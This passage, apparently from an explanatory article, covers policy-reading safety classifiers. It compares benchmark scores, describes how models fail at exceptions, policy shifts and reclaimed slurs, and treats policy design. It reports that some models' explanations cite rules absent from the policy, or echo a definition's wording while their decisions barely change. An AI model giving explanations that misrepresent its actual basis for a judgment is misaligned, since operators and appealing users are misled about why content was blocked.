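| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

In the first test, the model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. If the model is equally accurate on each policy and its errors are independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the score is useful mainly for comparing models on this test.

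OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's written reasoning can also refer to rules that aren't in the operator's policy, so it is an unreliable explanation to give a user who appeals.

Reading a policy for every message is also slow and expensive. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. This brings back some of the rigidity of fixed categories. If an operator widens its self-harm policy, the fast classifier may not pass the newly covered messages to the policy-reading model.

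OpenAI also still uses categories. It says Safety Reasoner classifies its models' output "against a detailed taxonomy". The company can change the taxonomy's definitions faster than it could retrain a classifier.

### Longer policies and newer models

In real policies, rules for overlapping categories are often written as exceptions. For example, "Put violence against oneself under self-harm" is an exception to the rule on violence. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle such rules. They used AI models to write 1,000 conversations and policies for each, then asked other models to list every rule that a conversation broke.

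gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gave exactly the right list in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 2.0% when the policies also contained exceptions and conditions. GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. The policies with exceptions were also longer, with about 29 rules instead of 16, so the exceptions may not explain the whole drop. A common error was applying an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

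When Zhang and colleagues gave the safeguard model one rule at a time, along with the relevant parts of the policy, its score with exceptions and conditions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Much of its difficulty therefore lay in finding and combining the right rules in a long text. Operators can do some of that work for the model, but it then has to run more times on each message.

Developers have since published other policy-reading models. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models to judge AI agents' actions under policies of 1 to 100 rules. The 4-billion-parameter version was 89.3% accurate on their own test and 71.8% on an outside one. *LPG* (2026) tries to reduce computation by having the model do most of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) includes tests on custom policies, with and without written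 reasoning.

### Training on one policy and testing on another

A model can score well under a familiar policy without having learned to follow policies in general. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this built from about 60 pairs of images. Each pair has an unsafe picture and a copy edited to remove the harmful part, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled the images under five policies, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss.

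The team trained a general image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The first row below gives the model's scores before this training, and the other rows show how many points it gained or lost after training on labelled answers. The scores are accuracy for L1 and F1 for the rest.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
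| Trained on L1 | +52.5 | −20.6 | −37.4 | −70.9 | −70.3 |
| Trained on L4 | +15.3 | −6.0 | +3.7 | +2.8 | −11.9 |
| Trained on L5 | −6.8 | −1.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 | +14.0 |

Training on L1 ruined the model's performance on the other policies, but L1 is an extreme case because every image is safe under it, so the model learned to always answer "safe". After training on L4 or L5, the model's average score on the four unseen policies changed by less than one point, though the L4 average combines a large gain and a large loss. After training on L5, the model scored 40.7 on L1 and 19.2 on L2. Piao and colleagues describe these results as severe drops, but the untrained model had scored almost as low. Training on L5 mostly failed to teach the model to follow other policies, rather than destroying an ability it already had.

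They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts. After this training, no score on an unseen policy fell by more than about five points, but scores on the training policy also rose only slightly.

F1 isn't a good measure of whether a model follows the policy. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a model that ignored the policy and flagged every image would have an F1 of 2 × 0.59 / (1 + 0.59), or 74%. This is higher than the untrained model's F1.

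Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, avoid this problem by showing a model the same image under policies that require opposite verdicts. Their Policy Shift Score rewards a model for getting such reversals right. The reinforcement-learning model from Piao's team scored 4.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 45.5. Song's team trained its own model on matched pairs of policies, adding this penalty:

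loss = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ is the model's "unsafe" score for an image under a policy that blocks it, and s₂ is its score for the same image under a policy that allows it. The penalty is zero only when s₁ exceeds s₂ by at least the margin m. The larger version of the model reached a Policy Shift Score of 72.1. Its F1 was 86.8 under familiar kinds of policy but 67.0 under new ones, so operators with unusual rules should first test the model on their own examples.

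### Reclaimed slurs

Some rules depend on information that isn't in the message. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with pride or affection, but the same word from an outsider may be abuse. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community.

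The systems' agreement with the community's majority label was low, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the slur against Black people, nearly every kappa was negative, meaning agreement was worse than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than most of the systems.

Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, and the paper's description of the models' task doesn't include that assumption. Some guard models also judged text by a different criterion. For WildGuard, the researchers counted "harmful" as "derogatory".

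Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This improved results for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma but worsened them for Llama 3 and a model called WildChat. They also report a gain for OpenAI's moderation model, but this gain is hard to interpret because its API returns only flags and scores.

ShieldGemma improved most, and its F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The new instructions lowered its average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The researchers attribute the gain to a general drop in scores, not to better judgment. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the model separated the two kinds of post slightly better, but it would also miss more real abuse.

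The added definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their decisions. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became common in the explanations, while details about the particular slur and community largely disappeared. An operator reading only the explanations could conclude that a model was applying the new rule carefully when it was mostly repeating the rule's wording.

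The audit didn't include CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard, whose training might make them better at following such definitions. But training can't replace information about who wrote a post, which the operator has to provide.

### Writing the choices into the policy

Before anyone can test whether a model follows a hate policy, the policy has to settle what counts as hate. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, divide this into five choices, drawing on law and social science. They wrote for researchers who label data, but the same choices can serve as a checklist for an operator:

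| Choice | What the operator decides |
|---|---|
| Target | Which groups the policy protects |
| Dominance | Whether abuse of a society's dominant group counts always, never or only in severe cases |
| Speaker | Whether it matters who wrote the message |
| Reference | What links the abuse to the group: a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic |
| Consequence | Whether the message must be liable to incite violence or hatred, or whether discrimination and insults also count |

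Requiring a message to refer to a protected group helps separate hate from harassment. "They should lock you up!" isn't hate under these criteria, even if the target belongs to a protected group, because nothing in the message connects the threat to the group. Adding a slur against the group would make it hate.

"People of your religion deserve a beating" names a protected characteristic, so it meets the conditions on target and reference. If the operator never counts abuse of a dominant group as hate, the message would be hate when sent to a Muslim in a mostly Christian country but not when sent to a Christian there. The operator also has to decide whether approving of a beating incites violence, and could settle this with one sentence in the policy.

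Rules that depend on who is speaking are harder to apply. An operator can exempt people who reclaim a slur against their own group, but it must then give the model information about the speaker or choose a default for when there is none. Khurana and colleagues found that none of the 20 English datasets they reviewed specified whether the speaker mattered, although 18 named the protected groups.

The criteria also allow an operator to leave a choice open on purpose, for example to learn which groups annotators think hate can target. This is useful in research, but in an enforcement policy it leaves the choice to the model.

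### What happens to overlap and comparison

A model that reads an operator's policy can remove the mismatch between the vendor's categories and the operator's rules, but existing guard models benefit only partly. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on random Bluesky posts. Its F1 was 0.14 with Meta's categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Meta had adapted Llama Guard 4 from a general model, which scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. This suggests that training on fixed categories made Llama Guard less adaptable.

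Even Shieldstral, a guard model built to accept different policies, did worse than the general model it came from, with an F1 of 0.13 compared with 0.35. It flagged 34% of the random posts, although human reviewers found only 2.7% harmful.

If a policy contains overlapping categories, the model has to choose between them, as an annotator would. Bluesky has separate labels for "porn", "sexual" and "figurative" content. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the full policy, and Gemma 4 often chose "sexual" or "figurative" where Qwen 3.5 chose "porn". Each model cited the rule for the label it chose. When the researchers reviewed these disagreements, they preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of the cases between "sexual" and "porn", but in only 62% of those between "figurative" and "porn". A rule about which label takes precedence might settle the disagreements between "figurative" and "porn",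 if the models could apply it.

Comparing figures across operators becomes harder when each writes its own policy, because they may define hate differently. Two customers who use a vendor's fixed categories with the same model and thresholds at least share whatever definition the model learned. Because operators can easily change their own policies, each operator's figures may also stop being comparable over time.

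The same flexibility could partly solve this problem. Operators could each enforce their own policy and also run a shared reference policy on a random sample of their posts, all using the same version of the same model. The resulting figures would still contain the model's errors, which may differ between communities, so people would need to check some labels on each site.

In the EU, a platform could ask the model to assign the official reporting categories directly. But the platform would have to write most of the definitions, and another platform could write different ones.
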